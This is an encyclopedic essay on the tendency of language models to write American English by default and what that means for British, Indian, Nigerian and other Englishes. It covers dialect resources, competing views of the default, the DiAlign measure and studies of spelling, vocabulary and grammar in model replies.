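# The American English default in language models and its effect on other Englishes

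## Varieties of English and the idea of a default

The American default is the tendency of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write American English when nothing in the request calls for it. Their answers often also assume an American setting, with dollars, Fahrenheit and ZIP codes. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, point out that the menus of both ChatGPT and Claude present "English (US)" as a primary English setting. Most people who use English are not American. Researchers disagree about how strong the default is, where it comes from and how much it matters to these other users.

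### What a variety is

A variety, or dialect, is a form of a language that a region or group shares, with its own vocabulary, grammar and conventions. Linguists use "dialect" as a neutral term, though in everyday talk it tends to mean an inferior form of a language. Standard American English, the codified written English of the United States, is one variety among many and is no more correct than the rest, but it has the support of dictionaries, schools and publishers, which many other varieties lack.

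Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, imagine three customers chasing a late parcel. The Indian customer asks the company to "do the needful" and "prepone" the delivery, meaning to do what is necessary and bring the date forward. The one from the north of England thinks "summat were up" with the courier. The Australian hopes to see the thing "this arvo", this afternoon. All three want the same parcel. Words and constructions like these are dialect markers: each signals a particular variety. (The researchers packed their examples with markers to make a point. A real complaint might contain one, or none.)

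Written varieties of English differ in spelling, vocabulary, grammar, idiom and conventions of politeness. Spelling differences, such as "colour" and "color", are the most visible. A "car park" in Britain is a "parking lot" in America, and an Irish writer may put "Sarah and meself" where Standard American English has "Sarah and I". *DialectLLM* (Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) treats spelling, vocabulary and grammar as the three pillars of written dialect, and much of the research covers only these. Among idioms, the British say "touch wood" for luck and Americans say "knock on wood". Politeness varies too. "Kindly do the needful" is an ordinary courtesy in Indian business letters, but a reader elsewhere may find it stiff or even slightly peremptory.

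Few of these differences are absolute. When Oh and colleagues asked a British annotator to rate how usual it is to replace "call" with "ring" on a four-point scale, the annotator gave it a three, because "I'll call you" and "I'll ring you" are both natural in Britain. The world's Englishes also don't divide neatly into American and British camps. Philippine English follows American spelling, but Canadians mostly follow British spelling while writing "organize" with a z, and Australians accept "eggplant", as Americans do, where the British say "aubergine".

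Many measurements of the default nevertheless compare American English with British English alone. Nayeem and Rafiei give a historical reason for this. British colonial expansion carried British conventions into the schools, courts, newspapers and government offices of India, Nigeria, Australia, New Zealand and many other places, and American commerce, media and technology spread American forms later. British English is therefore a usable reference point for much of the world, but it poorly represents features particular to Indian or Nigerian English, such as the Indian English word "prepone".

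### Who uses English, and how many

Speakers of other standard varieties, such as British, Australian and Canadian English, have codified norms of their own. An American default usually replaces their spellings, words and a few turns of phrase, and sometimes changes the meaning. Oh and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that receives an order for red pants in medium. A British customer would be ordering underwear, but nothing in the order looks British, and a model that assumes American English would buy trousers.

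World Englishes are the established Englishes of countries such as India, Nigeria and Singapore, where English arrived with colonial rule and remained in use in schools, courts and offices. They have their own norms, and their distinctive forms are not learner errors. Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret's *Introduction*, the guide to a large atlas of English grammar, describes many such varieties as having few native speakers but prestige at home, and gives Pakistani English as an example.

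Other varieties are just as systematic as the standard but carry a stigma. The one that researchers on dialect bias have studied most is African American English, which many Black Americans speak. It is an American variety but not Standard American English, so a model can consistently write American English without ever writing African American English.

Another group is writers of non-native English, who learned English as an additional language and may have any level of fluency. The usual way of separating them from speakers of World Englishes comes from the linguist Braj Kachru. In his scheme, as Kirkpatrick (2020) explains in *Englishes in the Expanding Circle*, "Outer Circle" countries are former colonies of English-speaking powers where English has an institutional role and local varieties developed. In "Expanding Circle" countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, English was a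 school subject, and learners tried to follow native-speaker models.

Kirkpatrick argues that this line has blurred. English is the sole working language of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members fall on both sides of it. Chinese speakers of English often put the cause before the effect, as they prefer to do in Chinese, and some Islamic schools in Indonesia teach pupils to end a sentence about future plans with "Insya Allah". Whether such habits are errors or the beginnings of a variety depends partly on who is asking. A student preparing for an examination probably wants a model to correct an unusual construction, whereas a Nigerian journalist may have chosen it deliberately. The model can distinguish between them only from the text and whatever the writer has chosen to mention.

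Estimates of the number of English speakers are uncertain because there is no agreed standard for how much English a person must know to be counted. The linguist David Crystal put the world total at 1 billion in 1985, 1.35 billion in 1997 and 1.5 billion in 2003, and new speakers can't account for all of that rise. In the estimates Kirkpatrick reproduces, the share of Japan's population that uses English falls from 20% in 2008 to 10% in 2020. Oh and colleagues use a figure of 1.6 billion speakers and say that more than 80% of them do not use Standard American English.

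American survey data allow a rough check of the figure of more than 80%. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* puts the number at 74.2 million for 2025, or 22.9% of Americans aged five and over. That leaves about 250 million who speak only English at home. Of the 74.2 million, 63.1% said they speak English "very well", which adds about 47 million. The total is roughly 297 million, or 18% to 20% of the world's English speakers, depending on the world total used. This supports the figure, which is if anything low, since the 297 million include many Americans whose everyday English is not the standard variety.

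Kirkpatrick counts about 335 million English users in the Expanding Circle countries of Asia, 276 million of them in China, and remarks that this nearly equals the number of native speakers worldwide. If so, the 250 million Americans who speak only English at home are more than half of all native speakers, even though Americans are a small minority of all English users. Arguments about whose English a model should write sometimes depend on whether a person is counting all users or only native speakers.

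### Why a model has to write in some variety

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The model uses everything written so far to assign a probability to each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and in doing so learns spelling, grammar and much about the world. Post-training then uses examples of good answers and ratings of better and worse ones to shape how the model responds to requests. According to Painter and colleagues, post-training can shift which forms a model tends to produce, but it can't supply dialect forms that the model didn't learn in pretraining. The company deploying the model can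 also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A retailer in Sydney might include "write in Australian English" there.

When a language model answers a complaint about a parcel, it can write "Your order will arrive on Friday" without choosing a variety of English. But a reply longer than a sentence or two will usually require a choice between "parcel" and "package", or between "apologise" and "apologize", which has no neutral spelling. The American default is the model's tendency to choose the American form when nothing in the request indicates which variety to use.

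A modest preference for American English in a model's probabilities can become a much stronger one in its output, even if no engineer chose it. Suppose the model gives "apologize" a probability of 80% and "apologise" 20%. If the program always picks the most likely token, the American spelling appears every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the British spelling appears in a fifth of replies. Even then, later predictions depend on the tokens already chosen, so a reply that opens with "apologize" is more likely to use "color" later.

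The default shows only where varieties of English differ, so Oh and colleagues started each of their test conversations from a word that differs between varieties. A conversation picked at random would seldom contain any given word of that kind.

The choice of forms is separate from framing, which is the country, institutions, laws, currency and measures assumed in an answer. A model might write to the customer in Leeds in correct British spelling but advise a claim with the United States Postal Service. It might also write "apologize" but get British consumer law right, and the customer would surely prefer that letter.

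### Understanding, writing and judging

People who say that a model "handles" Indian English may mean any of three things. A model understands a variety if it responds to what the writer meant, for example by treating "prepone the delivery" as a request for an earlier date. It writes in a variety if it produces that variety's forms, so that its reply to an Indian customer could pass as a letter from an Indian company. It judges the speakers of a variety if the forms in a message change how it rates or treats the writer, for example if a customer who writes "summat were up" gets a more condescending reply than one who makes the same complaint in Standard American English.

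Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Painter and colleagues write that a modern model will understand all three parcel complaints and answer each in Standard American English. That understanding is imperfect, since they also say that models often falter on non-standard varieties. Still, understanding and writing changed separately in their experiments. The last stage of post-training visibly changed how dialectal a model's writing was but barely changed its scores on tests of understanding. They conclude that users should have the option of a reply in their own variety, not that every user needs one.

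Two more terms describe what can happen to English when many people write with the help of models. Homogenization is a measurable decrease in the differences between texts or writers, and Americanization is a shift towards American forms. If the three parcel customers all ran their complaints through an AI writing tool and the results were nearly alike, that would be homogenization, even if they converged on British spelling or on a smooth corporate style that belongs to no country. Americanization can also happen without homogenization. For example, a newspaper in Manchester could switch to American spelling while its columnists' styles stayed as different from one another as before.

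### The atlas and the corpus behind the tests

To test a model on Indian English, researchers need a description of it that goes beyond a few well-known phrases. Much of this work draws on two resources that linguists built for other purposes.

The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, or eWAVE, is a free online database of grammar. The current version, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret's *eWAVE 3.0*, covers 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties, 26 of which are pidgins and creoles, languages that grew out of contact between English and other languages. Pronouns account for 47 of the features. For each variety, a specialist rated every feature A if it is pervasive or obligatory, B if it is neither pervasive nor extremely rare, C if it exists but is extremely rare, or D if it is absent. Two other codes mark features that do not apply and features on which there is no information.

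The atlas uses the ratings to calculate how widespread a feature is (its attestation) and how common it is where it occurs (its pervasiveness). Attestation is the share of varieties with an A, B or C. Pervasiveness counts each A as 1, each B as 0.6 and each C as 0.3, and averages over the varieties that have the feature. A feature with ten As, twenty Bs and ten Cs would have an attestation of 40 out of 77, or 52%, and a pervasiveness of (10 + 12 + 3) ÷ 40, or 62.5%. Kortmann and colleagues call these weights one choice among many. Builders of test data have since used them as probabilities. For example, Oh and colleagues, who had linguists rate the features afresh, apply a rule with the middle rating 60% of the time.

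Computer scientists find eWAVE attractive because its features can serve as rewriting rules. Painter and colleagues, for example, used a software library called Multi-VALUE, which takes standard English sentences and inserts the eWAVE features of a chosen variety. This produces texts with the same content in different dialects, with very little effort. But the atlas describes spontaneous speech, contains no spelling or vocabulary, and has a single entry for all of India. Native speakers also often find text made from its rules exaggerated or dated.

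The International Corpus of English holds actual texts. The project began in 1990, and twenty-six research teams have each been collecting a million words of English from their own country or region. Every team follows the plan in the project's *Design of ICE Corpora*, which calls for 500 texts of about 2,000 words, 300 of them spoken and 200 written, from telephone calls and cross-examinations to novels and examination scripts. The common plan makes the varieties comparable, but it leaves little material of any one type. The closest type to a parcel complaint would be a business letter, and the plan includes 15 of those per variety, or some 30,000 words.

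The whole collection is tiny by the standards of model training. Painter and colleagues obtained 18 varieties, totaling about 20 million tokens, and could not get others because the teams did not reply or the data were not in usable form. The American part available from the project contains only written English. The plan limits contributors to adults who were schooled in English in the country they represent, which suits a study of established varieties but excludes learners. The atlas has no entries for learner English either, so neither resource covers the English of a Korean engineer who studied the language at school and now writes it every day at work.

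## The main views of the American default

Views of the American default differ partly because commentators have different users in mind, and partly because they disagree about how easily those users could have got another kind of English. A Korean engineer who asks a model to tidy a report may be glad to get American English, because a reviewer can no longer complain about the language. An Indian manager who asks it to tidy an email may get much the same English and find that the model has removed "kindly do the needful", though nothing was wrong with the phrase.

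Some researchers consider the default unjust. Others see a benefit in a shared standard, or think the default matters little as long as people can change it. One can also argue that chatbots have only continued what was already happening to English.

### The default as an injustice

*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that the default is unjust. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is better or more correct than the others. Smith and colleagues call this belief false, since all varieties are equally capable of expression. They add that no real community speaks the standard, which is an abstraction that people can define only by contrast with the speech of marginalized groups. In the United States, it reflects norms associated with middle-class white men. The belief has practical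 effects. For example, researchers have linked "sounding Black" on the telephone to being refused housing.

Smith and colleagues describe how a chatbot could strengthen this belief. The model answers in Standard American English even when the user writes in another variety. People tend to trust automated output too much (automation bias), so some may take the model's English for the correct kind. Users who get worse answers in their own variety also have a reason to switch to the standard, which adds to the stigma on the variety they left. The researchers call this "digital code switching". Code switching takes a psychological toll in ordinary life, and they say more research is needed on whether it does so with chatbots.

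They also argue that the default results from companies and institutions deciding whose language to digitize, collect and filter out, and is not an accident of unbalanced data.

Colonial history is another reason why speakers of World Englishes might resent the American default. Nayeem and Rafiei trace British spelling to Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 and American spelling to Noah Webster's of 1828, which promoted simplified spellings as part of a separate American identity. The conventions that British rule left behind have lasted partly through bodies such as the British Council. A Nigerian writer who was taught British spelling at school may now get American spelling from a chatbot, with no say in either foreign standard. Sender Dovchin, an applied linguist at Curtin University, calls the danger "algorithmic colonialingualism". In Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues' *Generative AI and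 linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a written dialogue among sociolinguists, she says that AI could "colonise the language again" and points out that Australian Aboriginal English is missing from these systems.

Nayeem and Rafiei list epistemic injustice among their concerns but do not develop it. The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker and means a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, for instance when a listener's prejudice makes a speaker seem less intelligent or trustworthy. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez (2026), in *Equality Amongst Speakers of English*, apply the term to accent and dialect. A listener may discount what someone knows because of a pronunciation or a non-standard construction. The harm can also start before anyone speaks. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez cite the philosopher Amandine Catala on academics who learned English as an additional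 language and sometimes don't try to contribute because they expect nobody to take them seriously.

Shorten and Morales-Gálvez write about people, but a chatbot could also do this kind of wrong in two ways. The model might rate a message lower because of its dialect, or its output might lead human readers to see other Englishes as mistakes. Ugwuanyi and colleagues warn of the second, in which editors and reviewers treat a departure from the dominant norm as an error.

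A dispute over the word "delve", recounted in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026), shows how quickly readers can make such judgments. In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email containing "delve" and took the word as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Alex Hern, a *Guardian* journalist, suggested that African workers had taught ChatGPT the word during training. Ugwuanyi checked Hern's suggestion against a large corpus of online news. "Delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and rose to 4.68 in 2023. It was most frequent in Asian Englishes, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana did not rank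 near the top.

Graham's post is a good example of a reader discounting a writer over a word. But it is an awkward example of the American default, because ChatGPT was overusing the word, which Graham's critics defended and considered less common in American English.

Anyone who calls the default unjust has to assume either that people take a model's English as a guide to what is correct or that they lose something when it replaces their own. They also need to show that the American default itself causes the harm. Much of the evidence that Smith and colleagues cite concerns models that misunderstand or demean speakers of other varieties, and a model could stop doing both and still write "color". Critics of the default make two separate complaints, one that American English displaces other standards and one that any standard displaces all other varieties. A chatbot that switched to British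 spelling in Lagos would partly address the first complaint but not the second, because it would do nothing for a speaker of African American English.

Smith and colleagues say there is no single correct answer to whether a model should copy a user's dialect, because imitation can turn into caricature and refusing to imitate can help erase a variety. Their main concern is who decides. A few companies do at present, but Smith and colleagues would rather see communities build and control their own data and models. Their example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that gathered over 300 hours of recorded speech and used it to build its own speech tools.

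### A shared standard as a help

The traditional argument for a standard is that it helps people understand one another, lets governments coordinate and widens access to education. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that the benefits have never reached everyone equally.

The case becomes stronger once English is a lingua franca, a language that people with different first languages use with one another. According to Shorten and Morales-Gálvez, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks native speakers benefit because they can talk to strangers without preparation, work with people from many countries and buy services almost anywhere. He objects that they get all this free. Learning English takes about 10,000 hours by a common estimate, besides the cost of teachers and books, and he thinks native speakers should compensate those who learn it. A model that turns a learner's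 draft into standard English in a few seconds saves the learner some of that time, and native speakers don't have to pay for it.

The need is clearest in science. According to *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), a study of computer science publishing, all of the field's top indexed publications appear only in English. Lepp, a researcher at Stanford, notes that people have "celebrated" ChatGPT as a way for scholars with other first languages to adapt their writing instantly. Without such help, editors can reject their papers before any expert has read them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) argues that editors who reject manuscripts for their language alone waste valuable knowledge.

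Several of the linguists in the dialogue see the benefit, although most of them are critical of AI. Iker Erdocia of Dublin City University says the tools can be particularly helpful to early-career and multilingual researchers and to those whose institutions offer little support, though he is "agnostic" about claims that AI democratizes publishing. Maria Kuteeva, a journal editor at Stockholm University, finds that fewer manuscripts now need to go back for language checking, but more manuscripts arrive, and their correct English does not make the research better. Christian Mair of the University of Freiburg has no objection to authors using AI to improve consistency and clarity, and he considers both AI and English as a lingua franca to be permanent features of academic life. The tools can also help researchers who need to submit papers before reviewers become more tolerant.

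These arguments support a shared standard, but they don't by themselves justify an American one. The obvious argument for American English is coordination. If everyone gains from using the same forms, it may matter little which ones, and American English already has the most native speakers and a very large presence online. But a good lingua franca might not be especially American. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez mention anecdotal evidence that some multinational companies penalize native speakers for using idioms. A reader in Jakarta may find "knock on wood" and "touch wood" equally unhelpful, and "I hope so" would be clearer than either.

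The benefit also depends on who the writer is. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez think compensation makes sense for people who had to learn English as an additional language. They say it would "add insult to injury" for someone who grew up speaking English in India or Cameroon, because it would treat that person's English as deficient. The same objection applies to an AI tool that offers to fix it. Erdocia, who lives in Ireland, gives an example from his own writing. People there "avail of" a service, but human reviewers and AI writing assistants both flag the phrase and suggest "avail themselves of". A reader in Texas might pause over "avail of", but probably wouldn't misunderstand it.

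Defenders of the shared standard must also assume that AI removes the penalty on non-native writers without creating a new one. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, avoids "delve" and "underscore" in case reviewers think a machine wrote her work. She once ran a paper she had written without AI through a detector, which gave it an "unbelievably high" score. If prose in the standard style now attracts suspicion, writing that way protects an author less than it used to.

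Another remedy is for journal editors and toolmakers to change. The Scholarly Kitchen recommends that editors judge the science first and then help authors with the language where necessary. Gruber (2026), in *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master "Standard Academic English"*, concedes that AI writing can look like an equalizer, but asks whose voice it edits out and favors tools that reflect how people around the world use English. Both proposals would help, but students would have to wait for other people to act on them, and they can use a chatbot now.

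### The default as a setting

If the engineer could choose American English and the manager Indian English, much of the disagreement might seem to go away, because nobody would have to decide which English is best. On this view the task is localization, the routine work of adapting a product to its users, as software companies already do with dates and currencies.

The clearest example of this view is Painter and colleagues' call for an option. They say that a model that understands every variety but writes in one "has not solved the dialect problem; it has hidden half of it." They built the option by training three openly available model families to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

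Others emphasize what users can already do. Airemionkhale points out that the writing assistant Grammarly now lists Indian English among its settings, and that a writer can ignore any suggestion it makes. Erdocia notes that researchers can edit or rewrite a model's text to reflect their own linguistic identity. Kuteeva thinks scholars are responsible for protecting their own voices, partly by prompting carefully over several rounds.

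The default matters even when users can change it. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, agree that the loss of local expressions is "a design choice, not an inevitability", but they want tools to keep those expressions by default. In their example, a writer asks for an email to be "more professional", and the tool replaces "kindly do the needful" with "please complete the task". The writer didn't ask to lose a form of politeness that signals respect for rank. Some writers won't notice the change, and a learner may not know that the new phrase is American, and so wouldn't think to look for a setting.

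The option to ask for a regional variety also has to work. Airemionkhale asked two AI tools to put a paragraph of hers into Nigerian English, and one of them produced Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. A reply can also use a British spelling such as "colour" and still be American in its vocabulary, grammar and conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei accept that asking for a regional variety is a useful control, but they don't want it to replace audits of the training data.

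If models let every user choose a variety of English, people outside the community that speaks it can choose it too. Smith and colleagues describe a "Gen Z Translator" extension for ChatGPT whose output is frequently African American English under another name. They also fear that models will make it easier to pose as a member of a community, as Russian misinformation accounts have done by pretending to be Black people online. Many speakers of Australian English would probably not mind if a stranger wrote in it, but letting anyone choose a stigmatized variety can conflict with the interests of its speakers.

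Finally, readers often do not choose the variety of English a model uses. A customer who writes to a company's chatbot gets the variety the company specified, or the default if it specified none, so localization helps that customer only if the company sets it up.

### The default as one more change in English

English has always changed, and both the spread of American forms and the pressure to conform predate chatbots. Erdocia says that some journals have long demanded an ambiguous "good English", sometimes meaning American or British, and that academia was failing to deal with linguistic diversity well before AI. Ugwuanyi suggests that even "delve" may be a habit of written English that models amplified rather than introduced.

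New norms of English are developing at the same time. Cambridge University Press' *Taking the England out of English* (2026) introduces a book with chapters on their development in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, South Africa and Sri Lanka. Someone could reasonably conclude that the American default is a small influence on a language that is already changing in several ways.

Mair comes closest to this view, but he accepts only part of it. Mair (2025), a conference talk, described a "standardisation paradox" that began with simple spell checkers. Language technology makes English more uniform, though not necessarily along the lines of traditional educated usage. It may also make English more diverse by publicising non-standard varieties, especially those linked to popular culture. The paradox is a reason to doubt simple stories of decline, but it offers little comfort to speakers of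 other standard varieties. In the dialogue with Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Mair says the US standard is the only dominant English left in models' formal writing and calls the future "bleak" for written British Standard English.

Because of this paradox, people can interpret the same output differently. When the AI tool gave Airemionkhale Pidgin instead of Nigerian English, she saw the mistake as "a step towards visibility", since Pidgin had at least appeared. Mair describes the same pattern but stresses that the Standard Nigerian English found in handbooks is missing. A Nigerian journalist whose newspaper publishes in standard English would have little use for an article in Pidgin.

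The alarm is overstated only if chatbots are changing English in much the same way as earlier technologies did, and not much faster, which is uncertain. Films exposed people to American words, but a writing assistant can put those words into people's own letters. Showing that the trend is old also doesn't answer critics such as Ugwuanyi, who believe that the older trend was unjust too.

### The facts in dispute

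Some of these disagreements are about values, and many of the others are about facts. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez distinguish nine kinds of inequality among speakers of English, including unequal effort in learning it, unequal access to opportunities and unequal dignity. A model that drafts in American English might reduce the first two and worsen the third. People who agree on these effects could still disagree about whether the trade-off is a good one.

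Views differ partly on how strong the default is. If it affects only a few spellings, a menu setting may be enough to correct it. It is more serious if it extends to idiom and politeness, or to assumptions about which country's laws apply.

The harm done by the American default is harder to establish because the default affects people differently. It can be a relief to the Korean engineer and a loss to the Indian manager, so evidence of one effect doesn't refute the other. A fair assessment requires estimates of how large each effect is and how many people it reaches. It also requires separating the harm of American wording from the harm of being misunderstood or judged.

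The default may also spread beyond the text that models produce. People may pick up American forms from chatbots and use them in their own writing, or they may accept these forms in a draft without changing how they write themselves. Measuring the spread requires a baseline, since a rise in American spelling after 2022 is weak evidence if it was already rising at the same rate.

The argument for letting users choose their variety of English depends on how well instructions can override the default. A model asked for Indian English would need to change more than its spelling and keep using that variety throughout a long document. If instructions change only surface features, the companies that train the models have to provide the remedy.

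It is also unclear what users want, and one person may want different things at different times. The Nigerian journalist might want Standard Nigerian English for a newspaper in Lagos, American English for a magazine in New York, and no changes to a message to a friend.

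## How American the default is in spelling, words, idiom and grammar

A measure of the American default has to cover phrasing as well as spelling, since a reply in British spelling can still contain an American phrase such as "wait in line". Nayeem and Rafiei built such a measure, DiAlign, which scores whether a text is closer to American or British English, and used it to compare ten models.

### How DiAlign scores a text

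DiAlign first lists every run of two to five consecutive words in a text. "We went to the store at the weekend" gives 22 runs, from "we went" to "the store at the weekend". The program discards any run that contains the name of a person, organization or place, since names reflect the topic more than the variety of English. It also discards runs made up only of very common words, such as "to the".

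DiAlign looks up each remaining run in Google Books Ngram, a public record of how often phrases appear in scanned books. It takes the run's average frequency from 1950 to 2022 in American books and in British books, and drops any run that is missing from either set.

It then calculates a log ratio and a weight:

log ratio = log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency)

weight = difference between the two frequencies ÷ their sum

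A positive log ratio means the run is more common in American books, and a negative one means it is more common in British books. Each whole point away from zero doubles the ratio between the two frequencies. The weight is close to 1 for a run found almost only in one set of books and close to 0 for a run about equally common in both.

In an invented example, "at the weekend" appears 2 times per million words in American books and 16 times per million in British books. The log ratio is log₂(2 ÷ 16), or -3, and the weight is 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. DiAlign multiplies the size of the log ratio by the weight and adds the result, 2.33, to the British side. If the phrase had contained a word from Nayeem and Rafiei's list of 1,813 American and British pairs, such as "color" and "colour", DiAlign would also have multiplied the weight by 1.5.

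Suppose that "the store" appears 12 times per million in American books and 6 times in British ones. Its log ratio is 1 and its weight is 0.33, so it adds 0.33 to the American side. If the sentence had only these two runs, the British share would be 2.33 ÷ (2.33 + 0.33), or 87.5%, and DiAlign would label the sentence British. Longer runs such as "store at the weekend" can also count, so the same phrase may add to the total more than once.

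Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's American news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It matched 93.18% to the right country. Accuracy was almost the same, 92.91%, when they used only books from 2000 onwards. It was still 91.31% when they removed both the weights and the bonus for listed words, so most of the signal comes from how often ordinary phrases appear in each country's books.

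DiAlign made more errors on one variety than on the other. If American is the positive class in the published precision and recall, it labeled about 10% of the BBC passages American and about 4% of the HuffPost passages British. The test may also have been easier than it looks. The labels are based on who published each passage, and no linguist judged the English. American reporters write about school districts and English ones about county councils, so a method based on phrase frequencies can sort their work partly by subject.

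### Ten models asked for English

Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 300 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They left out any question that contained a word on their list, so that the questions would not suggest a variety of English. They told the models to answer "in English", in one paragraph of exactly 50 words. The models always output the most probable next token.

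The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign labeled American.

| Model | Developer's country | Search questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 76% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 75% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 69% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 75% | 73% |
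| StableLM 2 1.6B | United Kingdom | 74% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 74% | 72% |
| Falcon3 7B | United Arab Emirates | 74% | 66% |
| Velvet 2B | Italy | 73% | 71% |

Every figure falls between 66% and 79%. The developer's country makes hardly any difference. The five American models average 73.8% across the two sets of questions, and the other five average 72.5%. Even the British model gives American answers about three-quarters of the time. Each figure is based on 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of about five points, so most of the ranking in the table could be due to chance. Correcting for DiAlign's lopsided errors, assuming it makes them at the same rate here, would only widen the range to between 65% and 80%.

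In these percentages, an answer counts as American whether 51% or 95% of its weighted evidence is American. The remaining answers may not contain any British spelling. Many 50-word answers probably have no word that Americans and Britons spell differently, and their label then depends on small differences in how often each country's books use a phrase.

The topic of a question could also affect the label. An answer about baseball will probably mention a "home run", whoever writes it, and that phrase is presumably more common in American books. Topic can't explain the whole result, because the same questions produced fewer answers labelled American when the prompt asked for British English. But Nayeem and Rafiei did not have British people answer the questions, so nobody knows how American a British person's answers would look on this scale.

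The closest comparison with human writing comes from tests of six collections of training text, including books, Wikipedia and web pages. DiAlign labeled 72% to 80% of that material American. By this measure, the models are about as American as the text they learn from, though they could still be more American in spelling, which DiAlign does not score separately.

The answers were also short. Nayeem and Rafiei found almost no relationship between length and score, and the average American score was slightly lower for answers of more than 150 words (61%) than for those of up to 50 (68%). But only three of the smaller models wrote more than 150 words, and they did so by ignoring the word limit, so their answers are poor evidence of what a leading model does in a ten-page report.

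All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025. A short search found no comparable measurement of models released in 2026, so the strength of the default in current models is uncertain.

### Spelling

The most direct evidence on spelling is older still. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which long ran the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers sent it about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and told it to reply directly to each. For five varieties, the messages were personal letters from the International Corpus of English, and the rest came from sources such as Reddit and text messages. Two members of the team then classed the spelling of every message and reply as American, British or neither.

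British writers used British spelling in 45% of their messages and American spelling in 4%. The replies to them used British spelling 5% of the time and American spelling 33% of the time. The shift was similar for other varieties that mostly follow British spelling. Indian writers used British spelling in 59% of their messages and American spelling in none, but GPT-3.5 used British spelling in 9% of its replies to them and American spelling in 36%. For Nigerian writers, American spelling rose from 2% of messages to 45% of replies.

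American spelling did not always replace the British spelling that was lost. In the Scottish set, 67% of messages had British spelling, but only 4% of replies did. Another 26% of replies had American spelling, and the remaining 70% had no distinctively British or American spelling. Replies that did have a distinctive spelling usually had an American one. In the British set, 87% of such replies did.

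This is a stronger effect than a default in the strict sense, because many of these writers had just used British spelling themselves.

Studies of spelling also have to decide what counts as American, which is hard for words ending in -ize. British writers have used "organize" for centuries, and Oxford's dictionaries prefer it to "organise", but -ize counts as American in about 210 of the 1,813 pairs on Nayeem and Rafiei's list. A simple count of words on the list doesn't correct for this. DiAlign partly does, because British books contain "organize" often enough to keep the log ratio small.

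*Domain Regeneration* (2025) used Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, to regenerate Wikipedia articles. It reports, from inspecting several of the results by hand, that Llama 2 did not always keep an article's British spelling. Its examples of the American forms that the model preferred are "organize", "emphasize" and "decentralize", but Oxford spelling, a British standard, also uses these forms. A change from "colour" to "color" would have been better evidence of a preference for American spelling.

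The list can also err in the other direction. It counts "dialogue" and "catalogue" as British, although many Americans write them too.

### Words

Models that write American vocabulary can still identify British words. On the corpus website English-Corpora.org, *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* describes a test of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini on 92 informal words that are much more common in either American or British television, such as "awesome" and "knackered". GPT-4o classified every word correctly except "sweetie", and Gemini missed only "sweetie" and "whirly".

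A harder test used 80 words, each typical of one of 15 English-speaking countries. Both models named the right country for 48 of them, and at least one did for 63. They did well on words tied to a country's institutions or history, such as "Eurosceptic". Both missed 17 words, including the Ghanaian "girl-child" and the Singaporean "draggy", which look less obviously local.

A model that recognizes a British word in a quiz may not use it unprompted. Fleisig and colleagues looked for distinctively British words, such as "flat" for an apartment, in British messages and the replies to them. By the average of the two reviewers' counts, 32.5 of the messages and only 16.5 of the replies contained one. The replies often repeated British words from the messages. GPT-3.5 added a British word of its own in just one reply, which mentioned "timetables".

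If newer models behave the same way, a customer who complains about a "parcel" will get a reply that also says "parcel" but may go on to mention a "ZIP code". DiAlign can't show whether newer models do this, because it combines vocabulary with everything else in a single score.

### Grammar

Fleisig and colleagues also tested grammar by counting ten distinctive features of each variety, mostly grammatical, in the messages and the replies. GPT-3.5's replies to American writers contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did. For British writers the figure was 72%, so British grammar seems to have survived almost as well as American.

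The 72% shows mainly that GPT-3.5 wrote standard English, because American and British grammar largely overlap. The "British" features included the -s in "he swims", adverbs ending in -ly and ordinary relative clauses. Nine of the ten survived in the replies. One was vocabulary, and the other eight were grammatical features that American English shares. The American list had the same weakness. Of the nine American features that survived, only the singular verb in "the government is discussing" set American English apart from British.

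Most grammatical differences between British and American English are matters of degree. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* gives examples from a corpus of about 1.9 billion words of web text from 20 countries. British writers choose "try and" over "try to" before a verb 30% of the time, compared with 15% for Americans. They leave out "from" in phrases like "stop him from leaving" 63% of the time, compared with 14% for Americans.

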